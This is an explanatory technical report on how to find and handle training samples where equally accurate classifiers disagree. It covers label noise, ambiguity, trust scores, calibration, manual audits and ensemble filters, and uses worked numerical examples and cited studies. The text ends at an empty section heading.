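# Discarding or keeping training samples on which equally accurate classifiers disagree

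## What it means for equally accurate models to disagree on a training sample

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumor" or "no tumor" for a scan. Developers usually build one by fitting a model to a training set, a collection of samples that each pair an input with a label naming its class. They then measure the model's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, on samples outside the training set. Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers for particular samples. If those samples are intended for the next model's training set, its developer must choose whether to drop them, fit them like any others, or keep them but rely less on their labels.

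Suppose two equally accurate skin-lesion classifiers disagree on a photograph labeled "melanoma". The label may be wrong, the photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell, or it may show an unusual, correctly labeled melanoma that is important for training the next model. Dropping the photograph helps if the label is wrong but does harm if it shows an unusual melanoma, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

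In this report, a disputed sample is one that equally accurate models assign to different classes when none of them trained on it. Leaving the sample out of training guards against memorization, in which a model predicts a sample's label correctly only because that sample was in its training set. To get these out-of-fold predictions, developers split the training set into parts, train on all parts but one, and predict the classes of the samples left out.

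### Wrong labels and unsettled ones

Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class. It is random if every label is equally likely to be wrong, and input-dependent if the errors concentrate on certain inputs. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) illustrates the difference with paid crowd workers, who sometimes mislabel an example by accident and sometimes face one that is hard for any human to classify. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) places input-dependent errors near the decision boundary, where inputs from different classes can look almost the same.

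Random label noise is fairly harmless when comparing models. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with probability ν, below one half. A model with true error e contradicts the recorded label either because the model is wrong and the label is right, with probability e(1 − ν), or because the model is right and the label flipped, with probability (1 − e)ν. The sum is ν + (1 − 2ν)e. With 10% noise, a model with 5% true error has an expected measured error of 14%, and one with 10% true error has 18%. The gap shrinks, but the models stay in the same order. Diochnos stresses that this holds for any set of models, so models that tie in expectation on noisy labels also tie on true ones. This isn't guaranteed when the noise depends on the input.

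Some error would remain even if every label were recorded correctly. If an input belongs to class 1 with probability q, the best possible guess is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q). *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach. If a tenth of inputs have a 70–30 split between the classes and the rest are certain, the Bayes error is 3%. A model's excess risk is its error minus the Bayes error. The 70–30 inputs are ambiguous samples because the input does not determine the class, and careful people would disagree about it too.

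### The Rashomon set

Leo Breiman used the name of the film *Rashomon* to describe many models fitting the data about equally well. In the film, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's error. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes this condition as L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ, where L is a model's error on the data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. With θ = 0.01, the set includes every model whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest.

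Equally accurate models may still make identical predictions. When they don't, the prediction problem shows what Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) named predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* measures it in two ways, both relative to a baseline model that a developer would otherwise deploy. Discrepancy is the largest number of predictions that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the number of samples on which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline, and that model can differ from sample to sample. Ambiguity here is a property of the set of models, so a sample can count toward it without itself being ambiguous.

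Marx and colleagues used an optimization method to search all linear models on a dataset of US defendants used to predict rearrest. They found that switching from the best model to one within a percentage point of its accuracy could change 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), and that 44% of people received conflicting predictions from some model in that range (the ambiguity). When they instead fitted 1,100 models by varying the settings of an ordinary training method, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity was 10%. The number of disputed samples found therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly one searches for competing models, and a third model may disagree on a sample where two models agree.

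These counts come from the models' training data. This matters little for simple linear models, whose training and test errors were nearly equal (32.7% and 33.4% for the baseline), but it would hide most of the conflict between networks that can memorize their training set. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that the literature does not agree on the definition, and they count conflicts on training or test data.

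### How many samples two models can dispute

When two models disagree on a sample, at least one of them is wrong about it. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, they therefore disagree on at most a fraction e₁ + e₂ of the samples. Black and colleagues prove this for models with equal error rates, where the limit is twice the shared rate. They also show that this limit is essentially tight, because if several models each err on exactly one sample, and that sample is different for each model, any two of them disagree on exactly two samples.

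With two classes and equal accuracy, more follows. On a disputed sample one model must be right and the other wrong. On all remaining samples the two give the same answer, so they collect the same number of correct predictions there. If their totals are equal, their scores on the disputed samples must be equal as well, which means that each is right on exactly half. (With three or more classes both can be wrong in different ways, and each is then right on at most half.)

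If two models are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 samples, each makes 100 errors. If they share 60 of those errors, each makes 40 that the other does not, so they disagree on 80 samples, well under the maximum of 200. Each model is right on 40 of the 80, so always choosing the same model's answer would be no better than tossing a coin. Removing the 80 samples would leave the 60 shared errors in place, because the models agree on them. Shared errors deserve attention too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 61% of the photographs in a standard image benchmark that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall.

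"Right" in this arithmetic means matching the recorded label, which is usually all a developer can check. Suppose that 20 of the 40 disputed labels that match model B's predictions are wrong, and every other label is correct. Model A is then actually right on 60 of the disputed samples and B on 20, so their true accuracies are 92% and 88%. Only 2% of all labels are wrong, but the models appear equally accurate because those errors fall on samples where they disagree.

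How close real models come to the limit has to be measured. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that image networks differing only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, disagree with each other about as often as each one errs. With two classes and 10% error, two such networks would disagree on about 100 of 1,000 samples and both be wrong on about 50. The paper's proof assumes that the networks' averaged probabilities are neither overconfident nor underconfident.

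Larger groups of models disagree on more samples. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five medical-imaging datasets, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of these 1,000 models were statistically distinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the share of samples whose predicted class depended on the copy ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood-cell images to 50% for one on breast ultrasound.

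### Disagreement without a single wrong label

It is tempting to read a dispute as a sign that something is wrong with the sample. Marx and colleagues give a small example in which nothing is. Each input has two features that are either 0 or 1, which allows four combinations, and the dataset holds 100 samples of each. The class is positive when exactly one feature is 1. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, cannot reproduce this rule. The best it can do is get three combinations right, and there are four ways of doing so:

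| Features | True class | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | **+** |
| (0, 1) | + | + | **−** | + | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | + | **−** | + |
| (1, 1) | − | **+** | − | − | − |

Bold entries are errors. All four classifiers have 25% error, both on the training data and on new samples from the same source. Any two disagree on half the samples, so discrepancy is 50%, the maximum for two classifiers with 25% error. Ambiguity is 100% because, for every combination, at least one classifier disagrees with the others.

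Every label is correct, the two features fully determine the class, and no combination of feature values is rare. The models disagree only because they are restricted to linear classifiers. A developer who discarded every disputed sample would have no data left. Adding the product of the two features as a third input would let a linear classifier fit all 400 samples, which would end the disagreement without any change to the training set.

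### Four causes of disagreement

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests that conflict among good models may mean an input is fundamentally "difficult". As the example above shows, though, an input can be difficult for one kind of model and trivial for another. One cause of disagreement is a model class that is too limited, and three others lie in the data.

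Wrong labels are the most familiar cause of disagreement. Wrong labels near a sample shift the boundary between classes, and models that fit those labels differently end up with boundaries on different sides of the sample. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and recomputed the Rashomon set of small decision trees each time. The average difference between the trees' predictions tended to rise with the noise on most of the datasets and stayed about level on two. Their proof covers only an upper limit on that difference, so the evidence for the rise itself is experimental.

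A wrong label on the sample itself cannot affect models that never trained on it. If the sample lies in a clear region, these models will tend to agree on a label other than the given one. But input-dependent label errors cluster, so a mislabeled sample near the boundary often has mislabeled neighbors, and the models then tend to disagree on it.

Ambiguous input is another cause. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, consider tasks where the quantity of interest is a probability but the dataset records only the outcome, a 0 or a 1. If chance had produced different outcomes, training would have produced a different model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) finds that, in artificial data with a known truth, the conflicting predictions lie in the region where the two classes overlap. A theorem of Black and colleagues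 quantifies the connection with Bayes error. If the probability of a class is always more than c away from one half, the average disagreement between equally accurate models is at most their excess risk divided by c. With two percentage points of excess risk, this limit is 8% of samples when c = 0.25, but 40% when c = 0.05, which is too high to be very informative. Better models will therefore stop disagreeing about clear inputs, but they may always disagree about inputs for which both classes are about equally likely.

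Finally, models can disagree on a sample because it is rare, meaning that it is correctly labeled but has few or no similar samples in the training set. The data then does little to constrain a model's prediction, which depends instead on chance details of training. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and disproportionately for people from minority groups. This fits the explanation, though belonging to a minority group is not the same as being rare in the data.

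One sample can have several of these causes at once. An unusual case is often also a hard one to label.

### Discard, fit, or keep with less trust

A filter is a rule that discards samples before the final model trains, and the number or share it discards is the removal budget. The usual argument for filtering is that wrong labels teach wrong answers, and that losing a few good samples does little harm when there are many. Some people defend filtering even when the labels are correct. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) describes language models that got worse when they trained on difficult examples of which answer people prefer. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% did not fix the problem, which suggests that mislabeling was not the main cause. However, "difficult" here meant that the examples had high prediction error, which is not quite the same as models disagreeing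 on them.

Fitting a disputed sample means training on it like any other. In the extreme case, called interpolation, the model fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Defenders of fitting argue that models have the most to learn from the samples they find hard. Active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs people should label next, rests on the same idea. *REALITrees* (2026) chooses inputs by disagreement among near-optimal decision trees, but notes that label noise enlarges the set of such trees. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that accuracy on specialist terms in machine translation rose from 78.7% with only easy training examples to 89.9% with only hard ones, at the same volume of data. All of those examples had passed the same quality checks, however, so the result applies to hard samples with good labels and doesn't show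 what effect badly labeled ones would have had.

A developer can also keep the sample but lower its influence. One way is to weight it by a trust score, which estimates how likely its label is to be right. Another is to use a soft label, which spreads the training target over several classes, for instance 60% melanoma and 40% harmless mole. Soft labels are most attractive for ambiguous samples, where any single class overstates what the input shows. According to *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025), standard training on single labels for such samples makes models overconfident. Trust scores, however, often come from models much like the ones that disagreed. If those models' predictions for a rare melanoma are uncertain because they were trained on so few, a low score will reduce the influence of a sample that could have improved them.

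## Finding disputed samples and working out why models disagree on them

To find the disputed samples in a training set, a developer needs out-of-fold predictions for every sample from several models of about equal accuracy. If the developer splits the data into five equal parts, called folds, and uses three kinds of model, 15 training runs will produce one prediction per sample from each kind.

Related samples, such as two photographs of the same skin lesion, belong in the same fold. Otherwise, a model can memorize the label of one and repeat it for the other. Each model also trains on only four fifths of the data, so it is somewhat weaker than the final model will be. This probably adds a few disagreements that would disappear with more data.

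The developer then compares the models' accuracies on all the out-of-fold predictions and drops any model that is clearly worse than the rest, because disagreements between a good model and a poor one mostly reflect the poor one's mistakes. On small datasets, it is hard to tell which models are equally accurate. If two models that are each about 80% accurate disagree on 32% of 1,000 samples, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 1.8 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

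### Why predictions on the training data fail

Training each model once on all the data and comparing predictions on that same data fails if the models can memorize, although it would take less compute. Suppose a photograph of a harmless mole is labeled "melanoma". A large neural network that trains on it for long enough will predict melanoma, and so will every other such network. If all the models fit every label, no training sample is disputed, however bad the labels are. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, describe this as the basic obstacle to finding wrong labels at the end of training.

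Predictions from earlier in training give more information about disputed samples. Shwartz and colleagues trained groups of networks and recorded, after each epoch (one pass through the training set), what share of the networks predicted a sample's recorded label. For correctly labeled samples, this share usually jumped from near 0 to near 1, because the networks learned the same samples at about the same time. They learned wrong labels later and at different times. Averaging the share over all epochs gives a score that is high for samples that every network learned early. A developer without enough compute to train on many folds could use this score, but it will also be high for a wrong label that all the networks happen to learn early.

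### Split votes and votes against the label

A sample is disputed when models predict different labels for it. When label noise is random, a recorded label is more likely to be wrong if the models agree on a different label, but not if they merely disagree with each other.

Take two classes and three models, each of which names the true class for 80% of samples, with errors that are independent from model to model. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. In the remaining 48% of cases the vote splits two to one. Now flip 10% of the labels at random. A sample's own label does not affect its out-of-fold votes, so the vote splits on 48% of the samples with flipped labels and on 48% of the others. For 1,000 samples, the expected counts are:

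| Votes | Samples | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for the recorded label | 462 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 355 | 10 | 2.7% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 125 | 38 | 31% |
| 3 against | 58 | 51 | 88% |

The 480 disputed samples are in the two middle rows. Of these, 48 are mislabeled, the same 10% as in the whole dataset, so discarding every disputed sample would remove nearly half the data without changing the noise rate. Discarding only the 58 samples whose labels all three models contradict would remove about half of the wrong labels, along with seven correctly labeled samples. Among disputed samples, whether the majority of models agrees with the label helps predict whether the label is wrong.

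The 48% figure assumes that the models' errors are independent. Models that make the same mistakes split less often, but the noise rate among split votes still equals the overall rate as long as label flips are unrelated to the input. Real networks share many mistakes. Shwartz and colleagues point out that if errors were independent, the share of networks that get a sample right would cluster around their average accuracy, but in practice it is near 0 or 1 for most samples. Shared mistakes make a unanimous vote against a label less reliable as evidence that the label is wrong, because more correctly labeled samples receive such votes.

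Splits become informative about labeling errors when those errors are concentrated on inputs that are also hard for the models. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 samples are easy, with 90% accuracy per model and 4% wrong labels, and 250 are hard, with 50% accuracy and 28% wrong labels. The average accuracy is still 80%, and there are still 100 wrong labels. If the models' errors are independent within each group, the vote now splits on 390 samples. About 61 of them (16%) have a wrong label, compared with 6% of the remaining samples, so a disputed label is more likely to be wrong but is still usually correct. Only 57% of the labels that all three models contradict are wrong, down from 88%, because three models guessing between two classes are all wrong one time in eight.

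### Where people make labeling errors

Whether real labeling errors are concentrated among hard inputs depends on who does the labeling. Two projects collected new human labels for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three online workers to label each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, creating the dataset CIFAR-10N. Measured against CIFAR-10's original labels, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of images and were all right on 59.79%, so about 240 images received the same wrong label three times. If the workers had erred independently and chosen evenly among the nine wrong classes, one would expect three or four such images.

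Some of this excess comes from classes that look alike, such as automobile and truck. Wei and colleagues tested whether the particular image matters too by sorting the images of each true class into five clusters of similar appearance. If errors depended only on the class, every cluster of deer images would show about the same mix of wrong labels. The mixes differed far more than in simulated noise with the same class-to-class error rates (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). The p-value is probably too small, since the test reused the same images in ten repetitions, but the evidence for input-dependent noise is strong.

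CIFAR-10H covers fewer images but has more judgments per image. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary, so these images are probably more ambiguous than ordinary photographs.

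Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight networks on CIFAR-10's training images and compared their votes on the test images with human votes. The networks disagreed on 16.5% of all test images. They disagreed on 21.6% of the images where people gave different answers, three times the 7.2% rate where everyone agreed. But they were unanimous on the other 78% of the images that divided people. That figure somewhat overstates how often the networks miss real ambiguity, because an image counted as dividing people even if only one of 51 answers differed, and a single different answer can be a mistake. On a set of faces labeled by emotion, with at most ten human labels per face, the networks disagreed on 53.5% of the faces that divided people and 18.6% of the others.

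None of these studies directly measures how often the labels of disputed samples are wrong. Wei and colleagues showed where people make mistakes but did not examine where equally accurate models disagree. Singh and Pakrashi compared models with human disagreement, which is a sign of ambiguity but only sometimes of a wrong label. According to Guo, only 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test set differ from the most common human answer. Split votes are therefore probably linked to label errors, but ambiguity may well be the more common reason for a split.

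### Scores for how far to trust a label

A vote ignores how confident each model is, so many methods for finding label errors compute trust scores from the models' probabilities. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) defines a trust score as any number that ranks samples by the true probability of their recorded class, given the input, even if it doesn't equal that probability.

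Under this definition, a correct label on an ambiguous sample can count as mislabeled. Suppose 99% of patients with a certain scan are healthy and 1% are ill. An ill patient's "ill" label is correct, but even a perfect trust score ranks it near the bottom. George and colleagues accept this and call a sample mislabeled whenever the true probability of its label is below a chosen threshold. They add that the definition may not suit tasks where underrepresented cases matter.

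*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* compares four scores, listed here in slightly simplified form. In them, y is the recorded label, p(c) is the probability a model gives to class c, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Formula | Predictions it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | (1/M) Σₘ 1[model m predicts y] | From M models that did not train on the sample |
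| Mean confidence (the "Cleanlab" score) | (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y) | From M models that did not train on the sample |
| Area under the margin | (1/T) Σₜ [pₜ(y) − highest pₜ(c) among the other classes] | From one model at T points during its training |
| Loss | −log p(y) | From one model after training on all samples |

High values mean that the label is probably right, except for the loss, where they mean it is probably wrong. Once a model fits every training label, its predictions on the training data no longer help separate right labels from wrong ones, and the loss is close to zero for both. The area under the margin partly avoids this problem by including the early epochs, when the model has not yet memorized much. Shwartz and colleagues compute the margin from the network's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities.

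Suppose a photograph is labeled "melanoma", the only other possible label is "harmless mole", and three models give "melanoma" out-of-fold probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The consensus is 1/3, because only one model predicts melanoma, but the mean confidence is 0.53. A developer who flags everything below one half would flag this photograph if they used consensus and keep it if they used mean confidence.

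With two classes, the margin is 2p(y) − 1, so it ranks samples in the same order as confidence if both use the same predictions. With more classes, the rankings can differ. If a model assigns 0.4 to the recorded label and 0.3 to each of two other classes, the margin is 0.1. If it assigns 0.4 to the recorded label and 0.6 to one other class, the margin is −0.2. Confidence is 0.4 in both cases, but another class has a higher probability than the recorded label only in the second.

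A trust score alone does not identify disputed samples. A mean confidence of 0.5 can come from three models that each output about 0.5, or from two models that output values near 0 and 1. With more than two classes, a consensus of zero can mean that the models all predict the same class other than the recorded one, or that each predicts a different one. Singh and Pakrashi measure the disagreement with the entropy of the votes, −Σ r(c) log r(c) / log K, where r(c) is the share of models that vote for class c and K is the number of classes. It is 0 if all models agree and 1 if their votes are spread evenly over all classes. The formula does not use the recorded label, so it makes sense to compute this number alongside a trust score.

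### Following a sample through training

Dataset Cartography, a method that Swayamdipta and colleagues published in 2020, maps a training set using a single training run. After every epoch, it saves the probability the model gives to each sample's recorded label. A sample's confidence is the average of these probabilities over all epochs, and its variability is their standard deviation. If the probabilities in four epochs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, confidence is about 0.48 and variability is about 0.33. If all four are 0.1, confidence is 0.1 and variability is 0.

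The map plots each sample's confidence against its variability. Samples with high confidence and low variability are called "easy to learn", those with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn", and those with high variability "ambiguous". The last name can mislead, because it refers to changes in the model's predictions and does not imply that careful people would disagree about the sample. Wrongly labeled samples tend to fall in the hard-to-learn region because the model keeps predicting another class, but rare samples can land there for the same reason.

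Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, looked for a way to separate mislabeled images from correctly labeled ones that are hard to learn. They tracked the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high if the model spreads them over several classes and low if it concentrates them on one. On skin photographs and retinal images, entropy fell steadily for correctly labeled images and stayed high for mislabeled ones. However, the curve for a hard-to-learn, correctly labeled mole looked almost the same as that for a mole mislabeled "melanoma".

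The predicted class distinguished hard but correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones. It matched the label of a hard image in only some epochs, and contradicted the label of a mislabeled image through most of training. Li and colleagues combine the entropy and the predicted class in a signed entropy, which equals the ordinary entropy if the predicted class matches the label and minus the entropy if it does not. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the signed entropy is 0.61 if the label is the likelier class and −0.61 if it is the other. They add up each image's values over all epochs. The values for a hard image are negative early and positive later, while those for a mislabeled image stay negative for most of training.

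They flag an image if its sum falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, they move a random portion of the training images to an invented class, which makes those labels certain to be wrong, and average the sums of these images.

Oddly, the formula gives less weight to a confident disagreement with the recorded label than to a hesitant one. A model that gives 99% to another class contributes only −0.06, while an undecided model that leans slightly against the label contributes almost −0.69. The score therefore works only if the model stays uncertain about mislabeled samples for much of training. Li and colleagues found that it did, but they had changed the labels of their skin, retina and prostate images themselves. Wei and colleagues report that networks memorize wrong human labels more easily than artificial ones, which would leave less time to detect human errors.

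### When every classifier contradicts the label

The largest test of united opposition is Guo's study, which used ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two research groups have relabeled all 50,000 of its validation images. In the relabeling that Guo treats as the main reference, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and a label counts as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to its class. Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images and used 66 of them to measure how the share of wrong labels rises as more classifiers are required to disagree with an image's label. All 66 were trained with ImageNet labels, but not on the validation images.

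| Classifiers that get the image wrong | Images | Share with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 50,000 | 11.1% | 100% |
| One particular network, a ResNet-50 | about 11,500 | 28% | 59% |
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% | 43% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% | 21% |

The last column follows from the other two. It shows that a strict rule misses about four fifths of the wrong labels, because at least one classifier's prediction matches the wrong label on those images. When Guo tightened the rule by adding classifiers, each halving of the number of selected images multiplied the share of wrong labels among them by about 1.34. The relation also held up well for 36 classifiers from two other families, which Guo had not used to fit it, with an average prediction error of 2.4 percentage points.

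Most of the remaining images that all 66 classifiers missed were not especially hard either. About 26% of all the missed images had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labeled photographs of a single object.

Averaging the classifiers' probabilities finds mislabeled images nearly as well as requiring a unanimous vote. Guo ranked the images by the classifiers' mean probability for the recorded label and selected the lowest-ranked ones, taking as many as the unanimous rule had. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, compared with 61% under the unanimous rule. The two selections shared 77% of their images.

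The 66 classifiers behind these figures differ widely in accuracy, from AlexNet, an early and rather inaccurate network, to far better ones. Of the images that AlexNet gets wrong, 18% have a wrong label, compared with 42% for the most accurate classifier, so a strong model's disagreement with a label is better evidence that the label is wrong than a weak model's. The rule also requires only that every classifier miss the recorded label, so the classifiers may still disagree with each other about the correct class.

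The reference labels are uncertain. Under the other relabeling, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, as are 69% of the labels that all 66 classifiers contradict. At least one relabeling rejects the original label for 9,858 images, but both reject it for only 3,008. The relabelings differ partly because people in the other one only accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed.

The pattern was at least as strong on a newer collection, ImageNet-V2. A separate human relabeling found wrong labels on 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, compared with 11.9% of images overall. Guo also tested six models on questions about pictures, with ten human answers per question. Fewer than half of the annotators had given the official answer for 19% of all questions, compared with 66% of the questions that all six models failed. Looking for samples where every model disagrees with the label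 therefore finds ambiguous samples as well as labeling mistakes.

### Why correct labels in small classes look wrong

Scores based on confidence rely on a probability of 0.4 meaning the same thing for every class. In a calibrated model, about 40% of the samples given a probability of 0.4 for a class belong to that class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* notes that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be underconfident about small classes and overconfident about large ones. Such a model gives a whole small class low probabilities, so even correct labels in that class get low trust scores.

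The paper illustrates this with a dataset of two interlocking crescents. One class has 90% of the points and the other has 10%, and each has five mislabeled points. An uncalibrated detector gave its lowest trust scores to points from the small class. After calibration, the ten lowest scores included points from both classes.

Poor calibration can reverse the order of trust scores. Suppose a model gives a rare disease a probability of 0.35 for patient A and 0.40 for patient B, although 70% and 75% of patients with such results have it. Both patients have the disease, but only A's record says so, and B is wrongly recorded as healthy. The uncalibrated trust scores are 0.35 for A's correct label and 0.60 for B's wrong one. With calibrated probabilities, they become 0.70 and 0.25. Calibration also changes the model's vote on patient A from "healthy" to "ill", so poor calibration can distort vote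 counts too.

Developers can calibrate a model after training, using labeled samples they have set aside. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's outputs into corrected probabilities, while isotonic regression fits a rising step function. With two classes, neither method reverses the order of two samples that have the same recorded label, but both can change how samples from one class rank against samples from the other. With several models, developers calibrate each one separately, which also puts their probabilities on the same scale before averaging.

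In the paper's tests on 19 text and tabular datasets, calibration improved the detectors overall, as measured by the final model's test loss after filtering. The paper also reports that the method is robust to noise in the set-aside labels. But if those labels contain the same systematic errors as the training set, calibration will tend to fit those errors. Correcting a whole class also does little for unusual cases within it, such as melanomas without the typical dark color.

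### Putting the evidence together

Looking at similar training samples makes votes and scores easier to interpret. If there are many similar samples and nearly all belong to one class, a sample with a different label is probably mislabeled. If their labels are evenly mixed, the input may not contain enough information to determine the class. If there are few similar samples and their labels differ, George and colleagues see no way to tell rare but useful samples from wrong ones by looking at the data alone.

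The table combines this with the voting patterns. The explanations are starting points for a check, since each pattern can have other causes.

| Out-of-fold votes | Similar training samples | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for the same other class | Many, mostly with that other class | Wrong label | Have someone relabel the sample without seeing the recorded label |
| All for the same other class | Few | Wrong label or rare sample | Ask an expert, or collect similar samples |
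| Split | Many, with mixed labels | Ambiguous input, or several wrong labels close together | Have several people label the sample independently |
| Split | Many, nearly all with the same label | Model class too limited | Try a more flexible model or add a feature |
| Split | Few | Rare sample, perhaps also ambiguous | Collect similar samples and repeat the vote |
| All for the recorded label | Any number | Correct label, or an error that the models share | Check a random selection |

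### Checking a random selection by hand

If people check only flagged samples, they learn how many flags are justified but not how many wrong labels the models missed. Checking a random selection from the whole dataset lets them estimate both, as well as the overall noise rate and how often labels are wrong in each row of the table, including among samples whose label all models support.

Estimating the noise rate takes a manageable number of checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates the estimate after every check and gives a confidence interval that stays valid whenever the checker decides to stop. In tests that replayed existing corrections, the method needed a median of 980 random checks on CIFAR-10N and 1,539 on ImageNet to get within two percentage points of the true rate at 95.5% confidence. Checking more samples from large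 groups with uncertain error rates reduced these numbers to 790 and 1,394. The method weights the results to correct for this uneven selection, so the estimate remains unbiased.

Lin and colleagues grouped samples by their recorded labels and, in some cases, by details such as which camera took the picture. A developer could also group them by voting pattern. In the earlier example with 10% random noise, distributing the checks ideally among the four rows would require only about a quarter as many as uniform selection. The reduction would be smaller in practice because the developer wouldn't know each row's error rate in advance.

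Checkers should write down the correct class as well as whether the label is wrong, because the effect of an error depends on which classes were confused. In wildlife records from Kenya, Lin and colleagues found that wrong labels raised a measure of species diversity from 4.94 to 8.16. Mistaking cattle for lions adds a rare species to the record, whereas confusing two common, closely related animals has little effect on the measure.

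Guo had two strong AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge ImageNet labels, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. On random images, the pair found 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of the labels they flagged were in fact wrong. They did better on images that many classifiers had misclassified, where they found 68% of the wrong labels. An estimate of the overall noise rate from such judges would need correcting for their errors, but Guo found that corrections measured on one set of images did not always work for another.

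Human checkers also miss errors. Guo's human annotator, who worked without seeing any model's output, accepted 4 of 14 labels that were wrong according to both ImageNet relabelings. A second person would catch some of these. Recognizing an ambiguous sample also requires more than one opinion, because when a single checker picks a different class from the recorded one, the label could be wrong or the input could fit both classes.

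## Discarding samples with ensembles of classifiers

Checking labels by hand is slow, so developers with large datasets often use classifiers to choose which samples to drop. The best-known method comes from *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999). Brodley and Friedl were trying to map land cover from satellite measurements, but the three existing maps that supplied their labels agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface.

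Their filter works in three steps:

1. Get out-of-fold predictions for every training sample from several different learning algorithms. Brodley and Friedl split the training set into four parts for this.
2. Count how many classifiers contradict each sample's recorded label.
3. Remove the samples with too many contradictions and train the final model on the rest.

A majority filter removes a sample if more than half of the classifiers predict a different label from the one it has, and a consensus filter removes it only if all of them do. Brodley and Friedl used a decision tree, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training sample. They mixed algorithms because any kind of model should predict a different label for a mislabeled sample, whereas at least one kind may learn an unusual but correctly labeled sample, which is enough for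 a consensus filter to keep it.

Consensus and majority filters remove samples whose labels differ from the classifiers' predictions. Removing every sample on which the classifiers disagree with each other is a different rule, and it usually discards many more samples. With two classes, a consensus filter keeps all of these samples, because it removes a sample only when every classifier predicts the other class. A majority filter removes one only if most of the classifiers predict a class other than its label.

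### What three independent classifiers remove

For example, a training set might have 10,000 samples from two classes, with 500 (5%) mislabeled at random. Three classifiers, like those in the earlier voting example, are each 80% accurate and make independent errors. All three disagree with a wrong label when they are all correct, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and with a correct label when they are all wrong, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. At least two disagree with a wrong label with probability 0.512 + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and with a correct label with probability 0.008 + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104.

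| Rule | Wrong labels removed | Right labels removed | Samples left | Share of wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus filter | 256 | 76 | 9,668 | 2.5% |
| Majority filter | 448 | 988 | 8,564 | 0.6% |
| Remove every disputed sample | 240 | 4,560 | 5,200 | 5.0% |

The majority filter leaves much cleaner data, but more than two thirds of the samples it removes are correctly labeled. Removing every disputed sample leaves the noise rate unchanged, as before.

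Adding classifiers affects the two filters differently. With 11 independent classifiers of the same accuracy, a majority filter would remove 494 of the wrong labels and only about 111 right ones. A consensus filter would remove almost no right labels but only 43 wrong ones, because it keeps a wrong label if even one classifier errs.

### Why shared errors make filters worse

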